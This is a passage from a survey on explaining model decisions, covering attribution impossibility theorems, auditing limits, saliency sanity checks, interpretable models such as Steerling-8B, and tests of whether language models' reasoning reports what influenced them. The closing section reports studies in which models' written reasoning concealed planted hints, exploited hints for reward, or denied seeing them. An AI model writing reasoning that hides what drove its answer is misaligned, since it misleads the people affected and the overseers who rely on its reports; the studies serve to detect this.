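For the input in the top row, the second feature makes no difference as long as the first stays at 1, so anyone who wants a different output has to change the first. Yet with a uniform baseline, the exact SHAP values are 0 for the first feature and +1/4 for the second. Revealing the first feature raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 if it is revealed before the second, but lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if it is revealed after, and the two changes cancel out.

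Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but replacing v(S), the average output when the features in S are known, with a function based on sufficient reasons. For example, if v(S) is 1 when S is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise, the refused applicant's income gets 0, and the record and the collateral get 1/2 each. These scores match what the applicant could do about the refusal. However, computing them requires checking many possible sufficient reasons, which is hard when the model is a neural network.

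### Two models with the same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem affects every attribution method with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus the baseline average, as the three values in the loan example add up to −5/8. Linearity means that when a model is a plain sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and Integrated Gradients has them under mild conditions. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one.

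The researchers treat the recipient as someone running a statistical test. Suppose an applicant wants to know whether the lender's score rises or falls with income among people who earn about as much as they do. The applicant sees the attributions and uses some rule to choose between "rises" and "falls". The rule's specificity is its chance of correctly answering "rises" for the rising model it handles worst, and its sensitivity is its chance of correctly answering "falls" for the falling model it handles worst. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "falls" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The two always add up to 1 for guessing, and the researchers prove that no rule based on complete and linear attributions can guarantee a higher sum.

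The proof uses a rising model and a falling model with identical attributions, so any rule has to treat them alike. In the example below, income is the only feature. The scores follow straight lines between the incomes shown, and baseline incomes are spread evenly from zero to £100,000.

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | 20 |
| £40,000 | 40 | 60 |
| £50,000 | 50 | 50 |
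| £60,000 | 60 | 40 |
| £100,000 | 50 | 30 |

An applicant who earns £50,000 scores 50 under both models, and both have an average score of 40. Completeness therefore requires both to give income an attribution of 50 − 40 = +10. A pay rise of £5,000 would raise the score to 55 under model A and lower it to 45 under model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution. They keep the model the same near the applicant and change it elsewhere until the average gives the chosen attribution. With several features, linearity lets them do this one feature at a time. They assume that the features are continuous, that the baseline includes somebody outside the region near the applicant, and that the lender's type of model is flexible enough to allow these changes, as neural networks are. The theorem does not cover the loan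 model, because its three features are yes-or-no, but its +1/12 is misleading in the same way.

People draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' measure of survival.

Specificity and sensitivity describe the worst case, but the paper also gives two results for models that nobody trained to confuse loan applicants. The first concerns simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a bell curve. For a wide enough baseline centred on zero, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope more than a quarter of the time. The second comes from experiments on networks trained on eight standard datasets, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all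 tests.

The slope itself, which researchers call the gradient, is a better guide to very small changes. It depends only on the model's behaviour very close to the applicant, so scores at distant incomes cannot distort it. It does not help with larger changes, because the score may reverse direction just beyond the point where the applicant measured the slope.

### Querying the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. The refused applicant can find out whether income mattered by running the model once more with a low income. A single run at £55,000 is enough to tell model A from model B.

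Showing that a feature makes no difference anywhere in a range takes more work, because the output could jump between two queries. The method therefore needs a cap on how fast the output can change, called a Lipschitz condition. Suppose the score can't change by more than two points per £1,000, and the applicant wants to know whether it ever moves by five points or more between £40,000 and £60,000. Six queries, £4,000 apart, are enough. If the score moved by five points at some income, the nearest query would be at most £2,000 away and would show a change of at least one point. The cap doesn't help someone who has only the attribution, because models A and B both satisfy it, with scores that change by at most one point per £1,000.

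The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 random queries would detect a reaction at least 90% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the reaction is not confined to a corner of the range, where all ten features take extreme values at once. If the reaction is confined to such a corner, the same calculation gives about 22 million queries.

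A correct explanation of a model may be wrong after the model's next update. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information, chance events in training can determine whether a lender gets a model that relies mostly on income or an equally accurate one that relies mostly on the ratio. Any fixed ranking that puts one feature above the other will be wrong about one of these models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove this in general and report unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The average gives a stable account of what the data support, but it may not describe the one model that refused an applicant.

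### When an explanation rules anything out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues require only that an explanation rule out some possible behaviour of the model that the decision alone did not rule out. This is much less than requiring it to answer a particular question.

In the loan example, there are eight kinds of applicant and so 2⁸ = 256 possible models. An applicant who knows nothing else and learns of the refusal can rule out half of them, which leaves 128. If the lender adds that collateral would have changed the result, the counterfactual is informative because it reduces the number to 64.

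With continuous features there are infinitely many models, so the researchers need a more careful definition. They start from a class of functions representing what the recipient already knows about the model. The decision narrows the class, and the explanation may narrow it further. They then draw a random sample of people and list every combination of outputs that the remaining functions could give them. An explanation is informative if, for some samples with a real chance of occurring, it removes at least one combination from the list.

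An explanation can rule out some functions and still tell its recipient nothing useful. A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero for practically every applicant. Learning that the gradient is zero rules out trees that jump at exactly this applicant's income. But a tree that jumps a penny higher can make the same decisions as one of those trees for everyone in the sample.

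The results cover gradients, SHAP values, counterfactuals and anchors. An anchor consists of a rule that the applicant satisfies, such as "income below £30,000 and debts above £10,000", and the rule's precision, which is the share of people satisfying the rule who get the same result as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that the model is |
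|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with a capped slope | a function with caps on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | a tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision between 0% and 100% | a tree of any depth | a tree with a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree with a known maximum depth, or a function with a capped slope if the lender also reports the counterfactual's score |
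| Anchor with 100% precision | – | a tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

An ordinary counterfactual fails because it gives the model's output at only one point, which a random sample will almost certainly miss. The nearest counterfactual also shows that everyone closer to the applicant gets the same result as the applicant, and an anchor with 100% precision establishes the output across a whole region. Neither requires assuming that the model is simple, but both are hard to guarantee for a neural network. Günther and colleagues point out that practical programs search for a close counterfactual but can't guarantee that it is the closest.

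SHAP's failure is more surprising because its values depend on the model's behaviour across the whole population. But apart from the overall average, they depend only on inputs that match the applicant exactly on at least one feature. If every feature is continuous, a random person almost never matches the applicant on any of them. A deep enough tree can therefore put each person in the sample in a separate tiny box and give them any output without changing the applicant's SHAP values. The proof doesn't cover yes-or-no and whole-number features, which are common in real credit files and on which people often match.

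### Facts about the whole model

Suppose a lender approves scores above 50 and tells a refused applicant that an income of £62,000 would have scored 56. If the score can't change by more than two points per £1,000, any income between £59,000 and £65,000 would also have been enough. Without that limit, the lender might refuse the same person at £62,001. The lender's explanation is true in both cases, but the applicant can use it to plan only if the limit holds.

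A cap on the slope, or a maximum depth, describes the model's behaviour on all inputs, so the recipient can't get it from the explanation. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results in the table hold for any finite number of them (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap). A thousand applicants who pool their SHAP values are no better off than one if the model could be a tree of any depth. The information has to come from the lender's documentation, from a type of model whose depth anyone can see, or from somebody who has examined the model. A local explanation is therefore only as trustworthy as this information, which belongs to process transparency and would need an auditor to check it.

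The positive results guarantee very little, though. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, the end points that hold its outputs. The applicant's own case takes up one leaf, so seven remain for everybody else, and a counterfactual takes up another, so six remain. The counterfactual is informative only because it uses up that one extra leaf. At a depth of 30, that is one leaf in about a billion, so the explanation still meets the definition but tells the applicant almost nothing. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but by no means sufficient.

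The negative results cover only what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Lenders don't pick their models at random from all possible trees, so someone who knows how such models usually behave might draw conclusions that are probably right. The researchers leave this kind of reasoning to future work. They also accept that uninformative explanations can give useful hints to a developer looking for bugs, but they object to relying on such explanations where a wrong conclusion could have serious consequences.

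### Simple substitutes for a complicated model

If a local explanation requires knowledge of the whole model, the lender could try to explain the whole model with a simpler one. Rao's complexity-gap theorem, in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), states that an explanation significantly less complex than the model must disagree with it on at least one input. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, a measure from algorithmic information theory defined as the length of the shortest computer program that computes a function.

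The proof is by contradiction. If the explanation agreed with the model on every input, the short program that computes the explanation would also compute the model. But no program that short can compute the model, so the explanation and the model must disagree on at least one input.

The proof doesn't limit which inputs the model and a simpler explanation disagree on. For example, a lender's model could follow the simple loan formula for everyone aged up to 120 and use a long list of random answers for higher ages. The model is very complex because no short program can reproduce the list, yet the much simpler one-line formula matches it for every real applicant. This contradicts Rao's claim that the average error over the inputs that occur must also be above zero.

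The same gap weakens Rao's conclusion that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The conclusion follows if "error" means the largest error on any possible input. But a regulator who cares about error on actual loan applicants could still get all three for some very complex models. The theorem can't be used to identify those models, because no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

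The theorem also applies only to explanations that substitute for the entire model. An explanation of one refusal, such as "bad record and no collateral", doesn't predict what happens to anyone with a clean record, so it can be short and exactly true however complicated the rest of the model is.

### How many cases an outsider needs

The discussion so far has assumed an honest lender. An applicant who doesn't trust the lender has to ask whether the explanation describes the model at all. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers a group of applicants, or a charity acting for them, that pools the applicants' decisions and explanations to find out.

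They describe a local explanation as a region around the applicant plus a simple rule that is supposed to match the model inside that region. An anchor's region is everyone who satisfies its conditions, and its rule gives them all the same result. For LIME and gradients, the rule is a weighted sum with a threshold. An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the model for more than a chosen share of the people in its region. The outsiders want to estimate how many of the lender's explanations are bad.

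To check an explanation, outsiders need other people from the same region, so the number of cases they need depends on the explanations' locality, which is the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this number grows roughly in proportion to one divided by the locality. They give a method that succeeds with about that many cases, and prove that with far fewer, any method will fail at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations.

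This is not a problem for the loan model. If all eight combinations are equally common, "bad record and no collateral" covers a quarter of applicants, so a pool of 400 contains about 100 people to check it against. But regions can shrink quickly as the number of features grows. In the paper's example, the population lies on three nested spheres, and the model gives one result on the middle sphere and the opposite result on the other two. For a person on the outer sphere, any explanation that combines a ball-shaped region with a weighted sum either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With ten features, that limit is about one person in 20,000. With twenty, it is about one in 1.2 billion, and finding 100 people in the region would take a pool of about 116 billion.

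The paper's nested spheres don't resemble real customer data, and it doesn't measure how local explanations are in real use. It argues from published pictures that explanations of image classifiers are extremely local, but that anchors for tables with few features can probably be checked. The result doesn't cover SHAP, because a SHAP value comes with neither a region nor a rule to test. This is hardly an advantage, since outsiders then have no claim about other people to compare with the lender's decisions.

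Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that such explanations are trustworthy in complex settings with many features. They conclude that a guarantee requires a third party with more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data. Black-box access might already help a good deal. The outsiders in the proof cannot choose which cases they see, whereas an auditor with black-box access can invent applicants inside the region and submit as many as necessary, provided that the lender discloses where the region ends and the auditor knows which invented applicants are realistic.

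## Tests of explanation methods on models whose workings are known

The proofs show that explanations can mislead for some models. Finding out how often this happens with trained models requires experiments on cases where the right answer is known. To create such cases, researchers erase what a network has learned, plant a flaw in its training data, or build an artificial dataset in which they can remove one part of an input at a time. They then check whether the explanations match what they already know.

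### Erasing what the model learned

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image. It highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They took trained image classifiers, including Inception v3, a large network for photographs, and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. By the end, the networks retained nothing they had learned, so their saliency maps should have looked quite different from the originals.

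Guided Backpropagation traces the output back to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers scrambled. The maps from Guided GradCAM, which builds on it, also stayed the same. The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer, did change.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how one compared the maps. After several layers had been given random weights, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map, and the pixels with the largest attributions were mostly the same. But the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the category, became almost unrelated to the original signs as soon as the top layers were random. Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture remains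 visible in the map whatever the network does.

The researchers also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Guided Backpropagation nevertheless gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, as if its shape had determined the answer. An edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any model, produces very similar pictures. People had often judged saliency methods by whether the maps looked sensible, but this test showed that a sensible-looking map is weak evidence that the method explains the model.

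A later replication, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified gives different explanations when the model's weights are randomised, although the result depends on the randomisation technique. The test is easy to pass, since even a program that printed new random numbers whenever the weights changed would pass it.

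### Planting a shortcut

Neural networks often learn shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data but have no meaningful connection to the task. For example, one network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner that had taken the X-ray. Explanations seem well suited to exposing such flaws. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they deliberately chose training pictures that would make a classifier recognise wolves by the snow behind them. They then used LIME to expose this flaw, already knowing what to look for.

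Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help when the user does not know which spurious signal to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In the training images for one category, they planted a signal, such as a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as flawed if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that category. In the sound networks used for comparison, adding any of the signals moved less than 10% of the images into any one category.

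The researchers then compared three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects a category. When the researchers knew about the signal and looked at images that contained it, attributions and TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. Someone who does not know about the signal may see only ordinary images without it, and on those images none of the methods conclusively distinguished the flawed networks from the sound ones. Attributions also produced false alarms, pointing to a planted signal in networks that did not rely on it.

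The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some saw one of three kinds of explanation, and others saw only the predictions. None of the explanations let participants reliably detect a flawed model without a warning about possible shortcuts. Even with a warning, only TCAV helped, and only for visible signals.

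These results suggest that explanations are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. An auditor of the bone-age model could use an attribution to check whether the tag matters, but would first need a reason to suspect that it does, such as records showing that most images of young children came from one hospital. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and concludes that some methods may be effective.

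### When methods disagree

In practice, the first sign that an explanation may be wrong is often that another method explains the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they met such disagreements in their daily work. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the researchers also compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order of importance, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

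When two methods disagree, neither is necessarily wrong, as the SHAP and LIME values for the refused loan showed. But whoever chooses the method can then choose the explanation. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that this makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for meeting legal transparency duties, because the provider and the recipient often have opposing interests. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a provider can even make a discriminatory model's explanations look harmless.

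One response to disagreement between explanation methods is to train the model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to control the amount of disagreement during training. This could spare staff some confusion, but two methods that agree may share a mistake, so their explanations still need to be compared with how the model actually works.

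### Birds with removable wings

Researchers have proposed more than 400 measures of explanation quality, and studies that compared some of them found many unreliable. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) attribute this to the lack of a known correct explanation to compare against. They extended an earlier test called FunnyBirds, which uses computer-drawn birds made of parts such as wings, a beak and a tail. A researcher measures how much the wings matter to a network by redrawing the bird without them and recording how far the output falls. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird resembles images the network was trained on.

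Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes. They also turned each silhouette's outline into a sequence of up to 1,251 distances from the centre to successive points on the edge. For tabular data, they used three numerical features, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and measured how much the output changed when one feature fell by one step.

The test covered nine methods. Among them, RISE hides random parts of the input, LORE derives rules from artificial inputs similar to the real one, and DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activity for the input with its activity for a baseline input. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values, and the two versions of T-SHAP adapt them to sequences. The scores below measure the overlap between the importance a method assigned and the true importance, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match).

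| Method | Silhouettes | Outlines as sequences | Three-feature table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| T-SHAP (sliding window) | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP (regions) | – | 0.386 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

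No method did well on all the data types it was tried on. On the silhouettes, the scores were close together and varied greatly from image to image, with standard deviations above 0.4 for the three gradient-based methods. The ranking also depended on the measure. LIME had the lowest overlap but came first on a measure of how well a method separates relevant from irrelevant pixels, scoring 0.93 out of 1. The plain gradient scored 0.50 on that measure, no better than a random map. LIME was good at separating the bird from the background but poor at identifying which part of the bird mattered.

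KernelSHAP scored 0.007 partly because the researchers treated every point on the outline as a separate feature and, to save computing time, used a small set of typical sequences as the baseline. The network for tables was right almost all the time, but the one for sequences scored only 0.63 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The test is still valid, because the true importance depends on what the model does, whether or not its answers are correct.

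### Three choices that change the answer

The gradient scored nearly perfectly in the table because the benchmark defines the truth as the effect of a very small decrease, which is almost exactly what a gradient measures. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP compared the input with a baseline of zero, so they measured something different from what the benchmark scored.

The two questions can have opposite answers. In the benchmark, the correct label is "yes" when this score is above 0.6:

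0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

For an input with x₁ = 1 and the other two features at 0.67, the score is about 0.83. Setting x₁ to zero lowers it to 0.33 and turns the "yes" into a "no", while setting either of the others to zero leaves the "yes" in place. By this standard, x₁ matters most. But the sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1, so lowering x₁ by one step hardly changes the score. Lowering x₂ by one step changes it 32 times as much. A method that ranks x₁ first is wrong according to the benchmark, although it would be right for someone who wanted to know what the "yes" depended on.

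A baseline can also hide a feature completely. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, because the pixel doesn't differ from the baseline. If a network diagnoses a disease from a black patch on an X-ray, the patch cannot show up in the explanation.

When features are correlated, an auditor must also choose between versions of SHAP. Suppose a model approves high earners, rejects low earners and ignores where they live. Half the applicants are high earners who all live in one district, and the other half are low earners who all live in another. One version of SHAP fills in an unknown feature at random from the whole population. For an approved applicant, it gives income +1/2 and district 0. Another version draws the unknown feature only from people who match the applicant on the known ones. Because the district then reveals the income, each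 gets +1/4. An auditor needs the first version to find out whether the model uses the district, but may prefer the second to find out whether its decisions correlate with the district.

However, the first version runs the model on high earners from the poor district, who do not exist. A neural network's training data contains no such people, so its output for them may reveal little about how it treats real ones. LIME and other methods that alter the input have the same problem. FunnyBirds avoids it by training the network on birds with parts missing, but few developers train a credit model on applications with information removed.

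*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many disagreements and failures to choices of this kind and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices. Reporting them would at least let a recipient see that two explanations answer different questions, but it would not help with a method such as Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely depend on the model.

### Rudin's alternative

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further, arguing in a 2019 paper, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models...*, that high-stakes decisions should rely on models people can read directly. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a recipient cannot tell which kind of case theirs is.

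She also disputes that such models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Her best-known example is an alternative to COMPAS, the risk score used in American courts. It predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than a hundred pieces of information.

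Anyone who reads the list can see that it counts being young and male against a defendant, and can object to that. The rule may still be unfair, but people can argue about the actual rule instead of a doubtful reconstruction of it. The case for readable models is strong for a lender with a few dozen well-understood features, who should have to show that an opaque model performs better before using one. The case is weaker for images and text, where a single pixel or word means little and nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that performs well.

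### A language model with named concepts

The company Guide Labs has tried to extend the idea to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model trained from the start to express its predictions in terms of named concepts.

The researchers first needed a list of concepts. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with their topics, tone and purpose, producing about 14 million different tags. The researchers then grouped similar tags, threw out incoherent groups, had a language model name the rest and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts of the same kind as "gradient clipping" or "ranked-choice voting". A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages, with these concepts.

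Most language models turn a passage into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and calculate from it a score for every word that might come next. Steerling fills in hidden words instead, in blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), and it splits the hidden state into three parts before calculating the scores. One part is a sum of named concepts, another a sum of unnamed concepts that the model finds for itself, and the last a remainder. The score for a word y is then:

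score(y) = Σ kᵢ (Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ (Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Here kᵢ is how active named concept i is, from 0 to 1, and Kᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the concept. uⱼ and Uⱼ are the same quantities for unnamed concept j, ε is the remainder, and W_y is the list of numbers that represents the word. Each product in brackets is how much a concept adds to the word's score when fully active. If a concept for mortgage lending adds 2.5 points to the score for "collateral" when fully active, it adds exactly 2 points when active at 0.8. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each prediction.

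During training, the model is penalised for predicting wrong words, for missing the concepts in a passage, and for letting the unnamed concepts duplicate the named ones. Because the model is trained to fill in hidden words, an attribution method can use the "hidden" marker as its baseline without giving the model an unfamiliar input.

### What the concepts cost

To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models of two types, with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report a small reduction that stays constant as models scale. The layer makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters, and they expect this share to fall below 1% in the largest models.

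The evidence for larger models is indirect, because the comparison does not include an otherwise identical eight-billion-parameter model without the concept layer. The curves fitted to the small models predicted Steerling's error fairly well, but they are imprecise at larger scales. For the interpretable version of Steerling's model type, the 90% interval for the error that would remain with unlimited size and data runs from about 0.1 to 2.5.

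Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Training those models took 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap does not show how much interpretability alone lowers performance. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a partly different set of tests, compared with 55.4% for Llama 3 8B.

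Removing the remainder would force every prediction through the concepts, but when the team tried this in a smaller model, performance fell so much that they kept the remainder.

### What the concepts guarantee

The sum of Steerling's concept contributions is guaranteed to be exact because those contributions are the last step of the model's calculation. SHAP estimates and saliency maps, by contrast, are attempts to reconstruct a calculation from outside. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the rest of the model. If "mortgage lending" contributed 2 points, for example, the sum does not show why the earlier layers made that concept active.

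Concepts account for about 88% of the size of the contributions to a word's score, or 89% after instruction training. These figures include unnamed concepts, so the share a reader could interpret may be much smaller.

The names are also less certain than the arithmetic. The team showed people the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found them incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 of the concepts, the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, against 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the names of similar but different concepts. The automatic names were therefore good on average, but any particular one could still be wrong.

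A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The contribution reported for it would be exact, but a reader checking for discrimination would see only "sports". The training penalises this kind of leakage but does not rule it out. The team also trained the model to keep named and unnamed concepts separate, but this separation got worse during instruction training.

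If the concepts work as their names suggest, strengthening one inside the model should change what it writes. Late in the first stage of training, about a third of the less common concepts did not respond at any strength. The team then trained the model specifically to respond to strengthened concepts, and the average score for how clearly the text expressed them rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, so control remained partial.

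Steerling can also list training passages that resemble its output. Madsen and colleagues state that this search for similar text does not identify which passages caused the output. An auditor could use it to find out what kind of material the model had seen, but not to prove that a particular document led to a particular answer. A model's verbal account of its own reasoning has no built-in link to the calculation behind its answer, so it needs separate tests.

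### Models without an answer key

A deployed model is a harder case than any of these test models. A credit model may use hundreds of correlated features, each with a small effect. The benchmark table has only three features, and the planted tags and stripes dominated the networks that relied on them. An evaluator also can't remove income from a real application as cleanly as wings from a drawn bird, because another value has to take its place. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues accept that synthetic tests may miss the complexity of real applications and should complement other evaluations rather than replace them.

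Failure in these tests is therefore more informative than success. If a method produces the same map for a trained network and a random one, it is unfit for finding faults in any network of that kind. But a method that identifies the important feature among three may still miss it among three hundred.

A lender can narrow the gap by planting a fault in a test model of the kind it uses. It could add a false link to a copy of its real records, say between repayment and the branch that received the application, and train the test model on them. It could then give the model to staff who do not know about the link and see whether the explanations help them find it. This would test the method and its users on realistic data. But the test model is not the one that makes the decisions, and staff who find the planted link may still miss faults that nobody anticipated.

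## Tests of language models' accounts of their own decisions

A bank could also give the whole application to a language model, ask for a yes or no, and then ask for the reason. If the model answers "no", it produces the reason afterwards, in a new calculation on the application, the refusal and the question "why?". This calculation can draw on stored results from the one that produced the refusal, but ordinary training doesn't require the model to report them. Training mostly rewards text that resembles what people write or approve of. The reason will therefore usually be fluent and sensible, but the model could write "Your income is too low" even if income had no effect on the refusal.

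A model writes its chain of thought before its answer. Each token becomes input for the next, so the reasoning can change the answer, which a justification written afterwards can't do. But the reasoning doesn't have to affect the answer. The application is still part of the input when the model writes its decision, so the applicant's postcode can affect the decision directly without appearing in the reasoning. The model may also be on course to refuse the application before it writes any reasoning, in which case the chain of thought only justifies the refusal.

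### Planting a hint

To find out whether written reasoning leaves out something that mattered, researchers plant an influence themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did so in four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question with four options and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, say C. One hint claims that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
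3. Keep the run only if the model switches to C.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept runs in which it does.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. As Young recounts, they built patterns into the example questions in a prompt, or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hints tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged them, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. When further training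 led a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models used a hint but wrote that they had seen none.

Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download. Five kinds of written hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Young then asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Separately, Young judged the reasoning by searching it for telltale words such as "professor" and passing only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

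| Model | Developer | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | AI2 | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | StepFun | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 68.3% | 98.9% |
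| ERNIE-4.5-21B | Baidu | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | NVIDIA | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | AI2 | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | ByteDance | 39.7% | 37.1% |

These rates are much higher than Chen's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Changing only the judge moved Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68% to 99%, so a model's faithfulness rate means little unless the hints and judge are also reported. Model size explained almost none of the variation between models.

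How often the models acknowledged a hint depended on its kind. According to Sonnet 4, they acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% of those attributed to the professor, and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A bank's model may therefore often fail to acknowledge the influence of a note in the file that a colleague has already refused the applicant, because such a note is more like the professor's hint than the stolen key.

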